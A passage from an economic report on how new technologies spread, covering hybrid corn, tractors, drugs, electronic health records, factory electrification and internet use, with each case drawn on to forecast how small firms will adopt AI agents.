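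He credits the marketing instead. Henry A. Wallace had founded the leading hybrid seed company, and its salesmen offered a farmer free seed for half his land in return for half of the extra crop. They typically made the offer to one farmer on each lane so that the others could watch. Wallace became Secretary of Agriculture in 1933, kept his financial interest in the company, and used the department's publications to promote hybrid corn. The president of another seed company recalled that during the severe drought of 1936, hybrids in many parts of Iowa yielded about twice as much as other corn. The next year, the hybrid share of the state's corn acreage rose by 21 percentage points.

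The calculation is sensitive to the price of corn. At the 80 to 85 cents a bushel that farmers received in the late 1920s, $6 seed would have paid for itself with fewer than four extra bushels. Drought also cannot explain adoption everywhere. Meyers and Rhode used Griliches's archived records and found that hybrids withstood extreme heat better in Iowa but not in the other states they examined. Sutch's evidence covers the years before 1937, but most of the adoption Griliches measured came later, when the seed was better. The evidence therefore weakens Griliches's account of how adoption began more than it weakens his comparison of slopes.

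The free-seed offer has a modern counterpart in the supplier that charges for an agent only when it collects an overdue invoice. Such a supplier takes over much of the customer's risk, as Wallace's company did. These offers could bring in small firms before agents clearly pay for themselves, but some of those firms would leave once the offer ended. Iowa's farmers mostly stayed with hybrids, partly because the seed kept improving. In trials that planted varieties from different decades together, yields rose by an average of 1.16 bushels an acre for each later year of release.

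### Kenyan farmers who did not adopt

Hybrid maize also raises average yields in Kenya, yet many farmers there do not plant it. *Selection and Comparative Advantage in Technology Adoption* (Suri, 2011) follows farm households over several years and estimates how much each group gained from the seed, instead of assuming everyone gained the average.

The farmers with the highest estimated gains in yield were not using hybrids. They tended to live where poor infrastructure made seed and fertiliser expensive to obtain, which would have used up much of the gain. Another group had smaller gains and lower costs, and planted hybrids regularly. A third group gained almost nothing and switched in and out of hybrids from year to year. Most farmers' choices looked sensible once Suri allowed for their own costs and gains.

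She could not observe what a farmer would have harvested with the other seed in the same season. Her estimates rely on a statistical model that infers this partly from farmers' histories of switching, so they are less direct than a field trial. Other research in Kenya suggests that mistakes and procrastination may matter more than her results imply. Duflo, Kremer and Robinson (2011), in *Nudging Farmers to Use Fertilizer*, found that free delivery offered just after the harvest, when farmers had money, raised fertiliser use substantially. Farmers who were simply weighing profits should not have responded so strongly to a small saving in cost and trouble.

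Average savings from agents could mislead in the same way. Suppose an agent saves small firms $3,000 a year on average. A property manager with 400 tenants may save $12,000, while a hairdresser who takes card payments saves nothing and is right to ignore the agent. A builder whose records are all on paper might gain more than either, but would first have to pay someone to digitize them. Help with that work could lead the builder to adopt the agent, while a subsidy for the hairdresser would be wasted.

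### Why the tractor took forty years

Farmers could adopt early hybrid seed without changing much else on the farm. Tractors, which were a large purchase and replaced the horses, spread far more slowly. According to census figures, about 4% of American farms had a tractor in 1920, 23% in 1940 and just under half in 1950.

The first tractors could also do only part of a farm's work. They could plough and help with the grain harvest, but they could not drive through growing corn without crushing it. A corn farmer who bought one still needed horses for weeding between the rows, and had to feed them all year. The general-purpose designs that had appeared by the 1930s were the first that could replace all the horses.

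Manuelli and Seshadri (2014), in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, showed that a simple economic model reproduces the pace of tractor adoption between 1910 and 1960 without the obstacles that many accounts use to explain the delay. Tractors kept improving, and farm wages were low for much of the period. Horses needed more labour than tractors did, so they became the more expensive choice only when wages rose. In the model, wages mattered more than the improvements in tractors.

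Farm size mattered too, as it had for the reaper, but size and wages do not fully explain who bought tractors. Clarke (1991) found in *New Deal Regulation and the Revolution in American Farm Productivity* that many Corn Belt farms large enough to profit from a tractor in 1929 did not have one. She attributes part of the later growth in tractor use to government programmes that steadied crop prices and made credit easier to get. A farmer who might lose his land after one bad year had good reason to avoid a large debt, even for a machine that would be profitable on average.

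Agents that do only part of a job resemble the early tractor. If an agent handles 80% of the kitchen firm's bookkeeping but the owner still needs a bookkeeper for the rest, and the bookkeeper charges a fixed monthly fee, the agent saves her very little. Improving it from 80% to 100% would then save her much more than the first 80% did. Adoption can therefore stay low through years of steady progress and rise sharply after one more improvement. The tractor's financial barriers apply much less to agents, since a firm can pay for a $20 subscription without borrowing.

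### Precision farming and the large farms

The most recent farm technologies are a form of automation. Automatic steering uses satellite positioning to keep a tractor on course, which reduces overlaps and missed strips. Other precision tools record the yield at each point in a field or vary the amount of seed and fertiliser from place to place.

According to the US Department of Agriculture, 70% of large crop farms (at least $1 million a year in gross cash farm income) used automatic steering in 2023, as did 52% of midsize ones ($350,000 to $1 million). Small family farms, which make up the great majority of American farms, were much less likely to use it than either group.

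Acreage figures make adoption look more widespread among farms than it is. McFadden, Njuki and Griffin (2023), in *Precision Agriculture in the Digital Era*, report that farmers used automatic guidance on more than half of the land planted with corn, soybeans, cotton and several other major crops. Yet the US Government Accountability Office reported in 2024 that only 27% of American farms and ranches used any precision practice. The second figure includes cattle ranches and smallholdings with little use for automatic steering, but much of the gap arises because cropland is concentrated on large farms.

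Farmers have also been quicker to adopt automatic steering than tools that require them to interpret data. McFadden and colleagues found much lower use of yield maps, soil maps and variable-rate equipment than of automatic steering on several crops. Automatic steering saves effort as soon as the driver switches it on. A yield map shows where a field did badly, but someone still has to find out why and decide what to change. Small firms may likewise be quick to adopt an agent that files receipts but ignore one that produces a weekly analysis of their margins.

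Many farms get automatic steering when they buy a new tractor, much as a shop may get an agent through its accounting software. A small farm that keeps its tractor for twenty years, or buys second-hand, may have to wait a long time for the feature or pay to have it fitted. By contrast, an online accounting package can offer an agent to a two-person firm and a two-hundred-person firm on the same day.

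## Adoption records from medicine

Medicine shows how small organisations adopt technology when errors can do serious harm and one person is responsible for them. Many doctors work in small practices. A doctor who adopts the wrong treatment can kill a patient and be sued for it, a more serious risk than a farmer's loss of part of a crop to poor seed. The records are also good, because pharmacies keep prescriptions and insurers keep claims.

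### An antibiotic in four Illinois towns

The drug company Lederle launched the antibiotic tetracycline in November 1953. The sociologists James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel then studied how it spread among doctors in Peoria, Bloomington, Quincy and Galesburg. Their interviewers asked 228 doctors to name up to three colleagues they turned to for advice and up to three with whom they discussed their work. For 125 general practitioners, the team also searched prescription records covering 17 months. These records let them date each doctor's first use, whereas Ryan and Gross had to rely on memory in Iowa.

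*Medical Innovation* (1966) reported that doctors with many ties to colleagues adopted earlier, and that adoption among them sped up as in an epidemic, while isolated doctors adopted at a steadier rate. Its findings became a standard example of a product spreading through social ties. In *Social Contagion and Innovation*, Burt (1987) used the same data to ask whether doctors copied the colleagues they talked to or rivals with a similar position in the network.

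Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001), in *Medical Innovation Revisited*, doubted that doctors had needed to copy one another to adopt tetracycline. It closely resembled antibiotics they already prescribed, had fewer side effects and cost patients the same. A doctor could see within days whether it worked. Lederle also marketed its brand, Achromycin, so heavily that one salesman said "We swamped them". The company budgeted for 105 mailings to every physician in the United States in the first year, about two a week, on top of journal advertisements and visits from salesmen.

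The doctors' accounts resembled those of the Iowa farmers. Salesmen were the original influence for 57% of the doctors, and colleagues for only 7%. But when interviewers asked about the last source before adopting, colleagues made up 28% of mentions and salesmen 5%.

To test the two explanations against each other, Van den Bulte and Lilien estimated the chance that a doctor who had not yet adopted would do so in a given month. They let this chance depend on how many of his contacts had already adopted and on his own traits, such as his age and the number of journals he received. They then added advertising, which earlier studies had left out. They counted the advertising pages in three medical magazines and assumed that the effect of each page faded by 25% a month.

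When the model left out advertising, the odds of adopting were two to three times as high for a doctor whose contacts had all adopted as for a doctor with no contacts who had. When the model included advertising, the effect of contacts was no longer statistically significant under any of four ways of measuring it. A model with advertising but no contagion fitted the data about as well as one with both.

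The new result also has a weakness, because the advertising figures change from month to month but are the same for every doctor, so the effect of anything else that grew over the same months could be attributed to advertising. The paper also acknowledges that salesmen may make doctors aware of a drug while colleagues persuade them to try it, and a model with a single stage could miss the colleagues' effect. The paper has stronger evidence that, within any given month, doctors with more adopters among their contacts were no more likely than others to start prescribing tetracycline. Two earlier reanalyses had also suggested this.

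*Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion* (Iyengar et al., 2011) found that contagion did occur with another, newer drug, even after controlling for marketing. Heavy prescribers influenced their colleagues more than light prescribers did. The drug treated a chronic and dangerous infection, so doctors had more reason to consult colleagues who had prescribed it.

A sales campaign can produce an S-shaped adoption curve without any imitation. Suppose a company advertises at a constant rate, the effect of each month's advertising fades by 25% a month, and the chance of adopting rises with the accumulated effect until it reaches 20% a month. Then 5% of doctors adopt in the first month, 10.5% in the fourth and 9.2% in the sixth. A forecaster who fitted the Bass model to those figures would find a sizeable value for imitation, even though the doctors in the example never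 talk to each other.

Rapid early growth in the use of agents built into accounting software could likewise come from the vendor's marketing campaign and fade when the campaign ends. Before letting an agent do riskier work, such as paying suppliers, an owner will probably want to hear from someone who has already done so.

### Beta-blockers: cheap, proven and slow

Beta-blockers are inexpensive pills that slow the heart. In 1981 researchers stopped a large American trial of them nine months early because the benefit was already clear. Among heart attack patients who took the drug, 7.2% died, compared with 9.8% of the control group, according to the National Quality Forum, which endorses health care quality measures. Yet in 1997, sixteen years later, only 62% of cardiac patients received a prescription after a heart attack, according to *The Impact of Public Reporting* from AHRQ, the federal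 agency for health care quality.

Cost explains little of this delay, since the pills were almost free and doctors needed no new equipment to prescribe them. But doctors earned nothing extra when a patient survived, so they largely lacked the profit motive that drove farmers towards hybrid corn.

The economists Jonathan Skinner and Douglas Staiger revisited the argument between Griliches and the sociologists in a 2007 study, *Technology Adoption from Hybrid Corn to Beta Blockers*. They found that American states that were slow to adopt hybrid corn and tractors also tended to be slow to adopt beta-blockers half a century later. States with higher high-school graduation rates in 1928 and more social capital, meaning trust and participation in community life, tended to adopt faster. Adoption had little to do with income per head or spending on heart attack patients. A comparison of some fifty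 states cannot isolate a cause, but the price of corn seems unlikely to have slowed the adoption of beta-blockers.

Slow adoption of effective treatments led to more deaths. *Technology Diffusion and Productivity Growth in Health Care* (Skinner and Staiger, 2015) followed 2.8 million Medicare patients who had heart attacks between 1986 and 2004. Hospitals that were speeding up their adoption of beta-blockers, aspirin and treatments to restore blood flow achieved three times the survival gains of hospitals that were slowing down. Among hospitals with similar adoption, higher spending brought only modest benefits. Some of the difference in survival gains may reflect good management, which would speed up adoption and improve everything else a hospital does.

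Doctors prescribed beta-blockers to a larger share of heart attack survivors after the National Committee for Quality Assurance, which rates American health plans, began collecting figures in 1996. By 2006 the share had reached 98% among privately insured survivors over 35, and the committee retired the measure because there was almost nothing left to improve, the medical news service MDedge reported. Guidelines and training were also spreading in those years, so the rise cannot all be credited to public reporting. Nobody outside small firms tracks their office work in this way, for example by publishing how long they take to chase unpaid invoices.

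Later trials raised doubts about how widely the drug should be used. HHS, the US health department, described one in which giving it within 24 hours of admission increased the risk of a dangerous failure of circulation in some patients. Two large trials, REDUCE-AMI in 2024 and REBOOT in 2025, then found no benefit from long-term use in patients who had received modern treatment and whose hearts still pumped well. The appropriate level of use can therefore fall as well as rise. Doctors who insisted on checking which patients benefited were slow to adopt the drug, but some of their caution looks more justified now than in 2006.

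### Where the 17 years come from

People who write about medical research often say that a discovery takes 17 years to reach patients, usually citing a 2000 article by Andrew Balas and Suzanne Boren. *Does the "17-year gap" tell the right story about implementation science?* (Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti, 2025) checked 135 recent papers that cite the article and found that 77 cited it for the 17-year figure.

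Balas and Boren reached 17 years by adding up the results of separate studies, each of a different stage between research and practice. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) found that one of these stages took between 6 and 13 years, which could raise the total to 23 years. It also reviewed 23 papers on medical delays, only one of which followed a treatment through to use in practice.

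Two other studies also found a lag of 17 years, but they measured different intervals, so their agreement with Balas and Boren is mostly a coincidence. One traced advances in newborn care back through four generations of research papers, and the other measured the time from a drug's discovery to its sale.

The same article contains a more useful estimate. Balas and Boren looked at nine clinical procedures and calculated that they took an average of 15.6 years to go from a landmark study to use in half of the suitable cases. Getting the findings into reviews and textbooks took the first 6.3 years, and getting them into practice took the other 9.3. Balas and Boren found that use rose by an average of 3.2 percentage points a year, and calculated how long it would take to climb from zero to 50% at that rate. This assumes that use grows in a straight line rather than an S-curve.

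Forecasters should not apply either number to agents, because both include the years that a finding takes to reach reviews and textbooks, whereas a software supplier can tell all its customers about an agent on the day it launches. The delay also varies widely with the treatment. Morris and colleagues cite a study of heart attack care in which clot-dissolving drugs became a standard recommendation six years after a review of the evidence, while doctors commonly used another drug, lidocaine, as a preventive for 25 years with no evidence that it worked. COVID-19 vaccines reached the public less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome.

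### Electronic health records before and after the subsidy

Electronic health records, which replace a patient's paper chart, are the closest medical counterpart to office software. They are expensive to install, and a practice has to change how everyone works. In February 2009 Congress passed the HITECH Act, which set aside $19.2 billion to encourage their adoption (Kruse, DeShazo and colleagues, 2014, *Factors Associated With Adoption of Health Information Technology*). Starting in 2011, a doctor who treated Medicare patients could receive up to $44,000 over several years. Doctors who did not use a suitable system later faced lower Medicare payments.

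The figures below come from two federal summaries, *National Trends in Hospital and Physician Adoption of Electronic Health Records* (2026) and *Office-based Physician Electronic Health Record Adoption* (2026). The category "any" includes systems that are only partly electronic. A "basic" system can record patient information, place orders and show test results, and a "certified" system has passed a federal testing programme.

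| Year | Hospitals | Office doctors, any | Office doctors, basic | Office doctors, certified |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2008 | 9% | 42% | 17% | – |
| 2010 | 16% | 51% | 28% | – |
| 2012 | 44% | 72% | 40% | – |
| 2014 | 76% | 83% | 51% | 74% |
| 2016 | 88% | 87% | – | 77% |
| 2020 | 99% | 90% | – | 82% |
| 2024 | 99% | 95% | – | 91% |

In 2008, the share of office-based doctors with electronic records was either 42% or 17%, depending on the definition. The government's headline series switches from basic to certified systems after 2014, which makes adoption appear to jump from 51% to 77% in two years. Measured consistently, adoption of certified systems rose by three percentage points over the same period. A survey of AI agents that changed its definition halfway through could easily create a similar apparent boom.

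Hospital adoption clearly sped up after the subsidy. If we assume a ceiling of 100%, the logistic slope rose from 0.33 per year in 2008–2010 to 0.70 in 2010–2014. The evidence for office doctors is mixed. From 2006–2010 to 2010–2014, their slope for any system rose from 0.23 to 0.39, but their slope for basic systems fell from 0.29 to 0.25. These slopes are rough because they are based on only a few survey years.

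Comparing hospitals that could claim the money with those that could not gives a better test. Adler-Milstein and Jha (2017), in *HITECH Act Drove Large Gains in Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption*, found that adoption among eligible hospitals grew by 3.2 percentage points a year before the programme and 14.2 points a year during it. Among ineligible hospitals, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals, annual growth rose from 0.1 to 3.3 points. The difference between the two increases suggests that the programme added nearly eight points a year, provided growth in both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

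Dranove, Garthwaite and colleagues (2015) made a less favorable estimate of the subsidy's effect in *Investment Subsidies and the Adoption of Electronic Medical Records in Hospitals*. They studied independent hospitals and used a looser definition of adoption, under which the rate rose from 48% in 2008 to 77% in 2011. They estimated that without the subsidy it would have reached 67% in 2011 and 77% by 2013. Since the government also paid hospitals that would have adopted anyway, each additional adoption cost $48 million. The two studies are compatible if the subsidy did more to get hospitals to install complete systems than to get them started.

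Small practices started far behind large ones. In a national survey of doctors in 2007 and 2008, led by Catherine DesRoches, about half of those in practices of more than 50 doctors had at least a basic electronic records system, compared with about one in ten in practices of one to three. Much of the cost was fixed, as with the reaper. Doctors in a two-person practice also had to choose the software and move the charts themselves, and they saw fewer patients while they learned the system.

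Healthcare Innovation, a trade publication, reported in 2026 that adoption had varied little by hospital size since 2018. Closing the gap between large and small hospitals took a large subsidy, the threat of lower payments and about a decade. Small firms that might use agents have no comparable programme, although they also have far less to buy.

### Owning a system and using it well

The subsidy rules required "meaningful use" because Congress did not want to pay for software that doctors didn't use. Doctors had to show, for instance, that they prescribed electronically and kept an up-to-date list of each patient's medicines. *Facilitating Ambulatory Electronic Health Record System Implementation* cites a survey in which only 27% of the office doctors who planned to apply for the money had systems that could meet the first stage of the rules.

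In 2014, 74% of office-based doctors had a certified system, but only 51% reported having all the functions of a basic one. Some of the difference probably comes from doctors who had bought full systems but didn't use, or even know about, all the functions.

Small practices needed help after the purchase too. Under the 2009 law the government set up regional centres to advise them, and New York City had already started a programme that gave small practices subsidised software and sent staff to help. Ryan, Bishop and colleagues (2013) evaluated the city's programme in *Small Physician Practices in New York Needed Sustained Help to Realize Gains in Quality From Electronic Health Records*. They found that installing the software alone did little for the quality of care. Care improved in practices that had used the system for some time and had received many visits from the programme's staff (at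 least eight in the analysis). Practices that asked for many visits may also have been keener to improve, which could explain some of the improvement.

Hospitals also add electronic health record functions in stages, so *Forecasting the Maturation of Electronic Health Record Functions Among US Hospitals* used a version of the Bass model in which customers keep upgrading. Its forecast assumed that policy would not change, although a 2009 policy change had just overturned the earlier trend.

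Using an agent takes less training than using a records system, since the user can give it instructions in plain English. But New York's experience suggests that many more firms will have access to an agent than will have delegated work to it. Eight visits to every small firm would also cost far more than the subscription.

### AI notes and AI diagnosis

Doctors can now use two kinds of AI. An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the note for the patient's record, and the doctor corrects and signs the draft. Diagnostic AI looks for disease in scans, photographs or test results.

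AI note-taking has spread faster. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who used AI for any listed task at work rose from 38% in 2023 to 66% in 2024. Use for billing codes, charts or visit notes rose from 13% to 21%, while use to assist diagnosis rose only from 11% to 12%. These figures count doctors who reported any use and don't measure how many patients it affected.

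By mid-2023, American regulators had authorised more than 500 medical AI devices, but few were in routine paid use. Wu and colleagues (2023) searched 11 billion US insurance claims made between 2018 and mid-2023 for *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices Through U.S. Insurance Claims*. Only two uses had more than 10,000 claims each: assessing coronary artery disease, with about 67,000, and detecting diabetic eye disease, with about 15,000. Actual use was higher, because claims omit tools that hospitals don't bill for separately, including much of the software that radiologists use.

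Even AI scribes go unused in many visits when doctors have access to them. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, that randomly assigned 238 doctors to one of two scribes or to their usual way of working. Doctors with a scribe used it in only about a third of visits. One product reduced time spent on notes by 9.5% compared with the control group, and the other made no significant difference. Some notes contained clinically significant errors. The trial lasted two months, so doctors may use scribes more once they are familiar with them, and newer models may save more time.

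Size still matters for the more demanding tools. A 2025 federal data brief, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI*, covers software that estimates, for example, which patients are likely to deteriorate. In 2024, 71% of American hospitals used such software within their electronic records, up from 66% a year earlier. The share was 86% among hospitals that belonged to a larger system and 37% among independent ones. Among customers of the leading supplier of records software, 90% used predictive AI, compared with 50% of other hospitals. The leader's customers tend to be larger, but the figures suggest that hospitals use built-in tools where they would not use separate ones.

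Doctors have adopted AI more for writing notes than for diagnosis, largely because notes are easier to check. A doctor who has just seen the patient can notice if a draft note names the wrong knee. To check an AI's reading of a scan, she has to read the scan herself, so the AI saves her little time. If she skips the check, she may never learn which readings were wrong.

Scribes are also easier to pay for. A practice can buy a subscription without anyone's permission and recover the cost through less evening typing, extra appointments or more complete billing. A clinic that buys diagnostic AI often depends on an insurer agreeing to pay for each test, and the maker usually needs regulatory approval first.

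A doctor who signs an AI-drafted note is as responsible for it as if she had typed it herself. When AI suggests a diagnosis, she may be blamed for following it if it is wrong or overruling it if it is right. Digital Diagnostics, whose system detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the image, dealt with this by accepting liability for the system's performance. That makes it easier for a small clinic to buy the product without having an eye specialist to check the results.

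The same distinctions apply to office work in a small firm. The kitchen firm's owner can approve an agent's reminder to a late payer in seconds because she knows the customer. If the agent decides how to treat a van purchase for tax, she would need her accountant to judge whether it was right, and the tax authority will hold her responsible if it wasn't. Unless the agent's supplier accepts that risk or the accountant checks the result, she has good reason to delegate the reminders years before the tax return.

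## Adoption records from earlier business technology

American factory owners could buy reliable electric motors from 1885, but steam and water still drove about three-quarters of factory machinery in 1909. Economists often compare computers and AI with these motors because electricity was available for decades before it changed how most factories worked. Later business technologies, from email to robots, show which uses spread quickly and which stayed with large firms.

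### Electric motors in factories built for steam

Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) reports that electric motors provided under 5% of the power capacity driving factory machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. A logistic curve through the first and last figures, with a ceiling of 100%, takes about 30 years to rise from 10% to 90%, compared with about four years for hybrid corn in Iowa. Devine's figures measure horsepower rather than the number of factories, so one large textile mill counts for more than dozens of print shops.

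In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a metal shaft that ran the length of the ceiling. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shaft. The shaft turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop every machine in the room.

The first factories to electrify mostly replaced the engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a Connecticut textile mill in 1895, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. Other owners gave each department its own motor and short shaft, so one department could run while the others were idle. This arrangement, called group drive, typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%. But fuel was usually only 0.5% to 3% of the cost of production, so even at the top of both ranges the saving was less than 1% of total costs.

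Much larger gains came from unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. Owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, and overhead cranes could move materials through the space the belts had filled. Francis Crocker, an engineering professor who summarised manufacturers' reports in 1901, said output often rose by 20% to 30% or more with the same machines, floor space and number of workers. Manufacturers with disappointing results may have been less keen to report them. Still, a gain of 20% was so much larger than a saving of under 1% that engineers stopped selling motors as a way to save coal.

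Unit drive did not become the most common arrangement until the 1920s, partly because manufacturers had designed their machines for belts. In 1904, several of the largest lathe makers had adapted just 30% of their product lines to unit drive.

Manufacturing productivity grew faster after factories were redesigned. According to David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, output per unit of labour and capital had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups. Labour conditions also contributed, along with electricity, by giving owners a new reason to reorganise work. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier.

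Paul David's 1990 article *The Dynamo and the Computer* made electrification the standard comparison for computers. Pethokoukis (2023), in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, quotes David's explanation for the delay in electrifying factories: "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants". Owners with sound steam-powered buildings gained little by adding a motor and had to replace the buildings to gain more. They also needed architects and engineers who knew how to design for electricity, a skill they could learn only by working on many kinds of factory.

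The kitchen firm would be making the smaller change if an agent wrote the same payment reminders that the owner used to write. In a redesign, the agent might turn each signed quote into an order for materials, a place on the fitters' rota and a schedule of payments, so that fewer invoices fell overdue. The firm would not have to rebuild its premises, and it could try the new routine on one job. But somebody still has to work out the routine, and few people have yet done that for kitchen fitters.

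### Faster gains where power was cheap

David's account implies that reorganisation itself takes decades. In *Powering Up Productivity*, Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020) tested a simpler explanation, that electricity was at first too expensive to benefit most factories much. Early power lines could not carry electricity cheaply over long distances, so the price a factory paid for electricity depended on whether it was near a hydroelectric plant.

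The study used census figures for industries in large urban counties from 1890 to 1940. It compared industries that had needed a lot of power before electrification with those that had needed little, and tested whether the productivity gap between them grew faster near hydroelectric plants. This comparison removes the effects of any advantage that a county gave all its industries and of any trend that affected an industry everywhere.

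By 1900, the gap between industries that used a lot of power and those that used little was already growing faster near the plants. By 1920, an industry at the 75th percentile of power use had gained about 10% more on one at the 25th percentile if the two were within 70 kilometres of a plant than if they were farther away. Within ten years of electricity's arrival, the heavy power users near the plants had also invested more in equipment and changed their mix of workers. When Fiszbein and colleagues ignored location and compared only industries, they found the familiar long delay. The delay in the national figures was therefore largely due to cheap power reaching most places late.

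Census totals cannot show whether a given factory rearranged its machines, so some of the early gain may have come from cheaper power alone. The result still weakens the argument that agents must take a generation because electric motors did. In trades where an agent already handles the usual documents and software well, small firms could reorganise within a few years, even if average adoption among small firms stays low.

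The gains also reached industries made up of small firms. Electrification raised both output and employment in places where an industry's firms were initially small, and raised productivity without adding jobs where they were initially large.

### Reorganisation that the accounts leave out

A firm that reorganises around a new technology can look less productive while it does so. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, model this effect. Economists usually measure productivity growth as the growth in output that labour and capital do not explain:

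g_A = g_Y − s_K g_K − s_N g_N

Here g_Y, g_K and g_N are the growth rates of output, capital and labour, s_K and s_N are the shares of output paid to capital and labour, and g_A is productivity growth. When staff spend a month writing new procedures and cleaning up data, they produce something of lasting value that official statistics mostly leave out, so measured output is too low at first. Later the procedures help to produce more goods, but the statistics do not count them as capital, so measured productivity grows too fast.

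Suppose the kitchen firm's ten workers produce $1 million of kitchen work a year after paying for materials. They spend 6% of their time in the first year and 4% in the second reorganising around an agent. The new routines add $20,000 of kitchen work in the second year and $50,000 in the third. To correct the figures, we count the reorganisation as output when the staff do it, then charge the firm 20% a year for using what they built, as if it were a machine.

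| Thousands of dollars | Kitchen work | Reorganisation | Charge for earlier reorganisation | Measured productivity (year 0 = 100) | Corrected productivity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Year 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Year 1 | 940 | 60 | 0 | 94 | 100 |
| Year 2 | 980 | 40 | 12 | 98 | 100.8 |
| Year 3 | 1,050 | 0 | 20 | 105 | 103 |

Measured productivity falls by 6% and then rises to 5% above where it started, which gives the curve its J shape. Corrected productivity never falls and ends up only 3% higher. An owner who judged the agent at the end of the first year would see $60,000 of lost work and might cancel it. A survey would then count the firm as having tried an agent and given up, although the firm had already borne most of the cost.

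Brynjolfsson and colleagues use share prices to estimate hidden investment across the whole economy. When investors value a company at far more than its recorded assets, the researchers attribute part of the difference to software skills, procedures and training. After they corrected for the hidden investment that accompanies computer hardware and software, American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than in the official figures. High share prices can also reflect market power or optimism, in which case the correction is too large. A kitchen firm has no share price, so the estimate is a poor guide to how much small firms invest in this way.

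Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019), in a brief also called *The Productivity J-Curve*, asked how much unrecorded investment alongside AI was needed to explain the slowdown in American growth after 2010. Companies were then spending $26 billion to $39 billion a year on AI. Each dollar would have had to come with another $2.70 to $4.10 of unrecorded investment to account for the output missing in 2017. They thought this ratio was plausible because earlier research had put the market value associated with a dollar of computer equipment as high as $11, with a wide margin of error. But AI spending had been much smaller a few years before, so they concluded that AI probably did not explain most of the slowdown.

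The J-curve's dip in measured productivity is likely only while firms are rapidly increasing their investment. Research and development also brings large hidden investments, but spending on it has grown steadily for decades, so the two errors roughly cancel. If small firms all adopted agents within a few years, their measured productivity could stagnate during those years, and a government that used productivity to track adoption would miss it.

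### Email and electronic commerce in 2000

The closest parallel to chatbots and agents is the early commercial internet. Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein (2002) studied its spread in *Digital Dispersion*, using a market research company's records on 86,879 American business establishments with 100 or more employees. An establishment is a single workplace, so each store in a chain counts separately. The records ran to the end of 2000, about five years after the internet opened fully to commerce.

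They separated two levels of internet use. "Participation" meant basic access, such as for email and browsing. "Enhancement" meant using the internet to change how the business worked, and an establishment qualified only if it had committed to at least two substantial projects, such as online purchasing, customer service or internet-based resource planning.

After adjusting the sample to match all American establishments of that size, they found participation in 88.6% and enhancement in 12.6%. So only about one in seven online workplaces had used the internet to change their processes. Including establishments that had just begun to experiment raised enhancement to 23.2%. Participation had spread quickly, and they knew of no earlier major technology that had reached such a variety of industries as fast.

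Participation also varied little between industries. It was at least 90% in all but four of the broad industry groups, and even in retail it was about 80%. Enhancement varied much more. It reached 27.9% in the management of companies, mostly head offices and financial holding companies, but only 5.6% in restaurants and bars and 4.7% in ground passenger transport, such as buses and taxis. The leading industries were largely the ones that had led in computing two decades earlier. Firms that already had technical staff and digital records could add the next technology more cheaply.

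A similar split appeared between cities and the countryside. *City or Country*, a later summary by Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein (2004), compared establishments of the same size and industry. Rural establishments were slightly more likely than urban ones to have basic access, which saved them the cost of doing business at a distance. But they were about one percentage point less likely to reach enhancement, a noticeable gap when the average was 12.6%. Forman and colleagues attribute the gap to the shortage of consultants and specialist firms outside cities, since adapting the internet to a particular business often took outside help.

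None of these figures covers small firms. Earlier research had found that smaller businesses were less likely to have internet access and that very small establishments rarely made the deeper investments. The share of ten-person firms that had reached enhancement was therefore presumably much lower than the 12.6% among workplaces with at least 100 employees.

A chatbot resembles email in this comparison, because the kitchen firm's owner can start using one immediately without changing anything else. An agent that orders materials and schedules fitters resembles enhancement, because it needs access to the firm's records and changes who does what. The history of the internet therefore gives no reason to expect agents to spread as fast as chatbots.

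The parallel is imperfect, though, because small firms in 2000 could rarely afford the programmers needed to link a website to a stock system, whereas an agent can write much of that connecting code itself or work through the same screens as staff. If agents remove most of the need for outside specialists, they also remove one of the main reasons enhancement was rare. The owner would still have to decide what the agent may do and check its work.

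### Size gaps in mature software

Enhancement spread after 2000 but is still much less common in small firms. The Brussels Times' *Large firms dominate EU e-business adoption, leaving small ones far behind* reports Eurostat's 2025 figures for three kinds of business software. Resource-planning systems keep functions such as orders, stock and accounts in one place, customer-management systems track dealings with customers, and business-intelligence software analyses data to support decisions. In Eurostat's survey, small enterprises have 10 to 49 employees and large ones have at least 250.

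| Share of EU enterprises using it, 2025 | Small | Large |
|---|---:|---:|
| Resource planning | 41% | 89% |
| Customer management | 25% | 65% |
| Business intelligence | 11% | 69% |

Companies have sold resource-planning systems since the 1990s, so few small firms can still be unaware of them. For most of the other 59%, the software probably creates more work than it saves. A ten-person firm can track its orders on a whiteboard. Adoption among small firms therefore appears to level off at a lower share than among large firms, rather than reaching the same share a few years later.

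The gap is widest for business intelligence software, which large enterprises are about six times as likely to use as small ones. The software produces charts that somebody has to interpret and act on, like the yield maps that farmers neglected in favour of automatic steering. Large companies employ analysts to do this, whereas the owner of a small firm would have to do it on top of running the business.

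These figures give reason to doubt that nearly all small firms will eventually delegate work to agents. Firms with fewer than ten employees, which Eurostat's survey leaves out, are the most numerous and probably use such software least. Agents could still spread further than this software has, because they could act on a firm's data as well as present it, and even a firm too small for resource-planning software sends invoices that an agent could handle.

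Adoption varied by country as well as by firm size. In Denmark and Finland, 73% of enterprises used at least one of the three kinds of software, compared with 31% in Bulgaria. A single forecast for small firms in Europe would therefore hide a large difference between countries.

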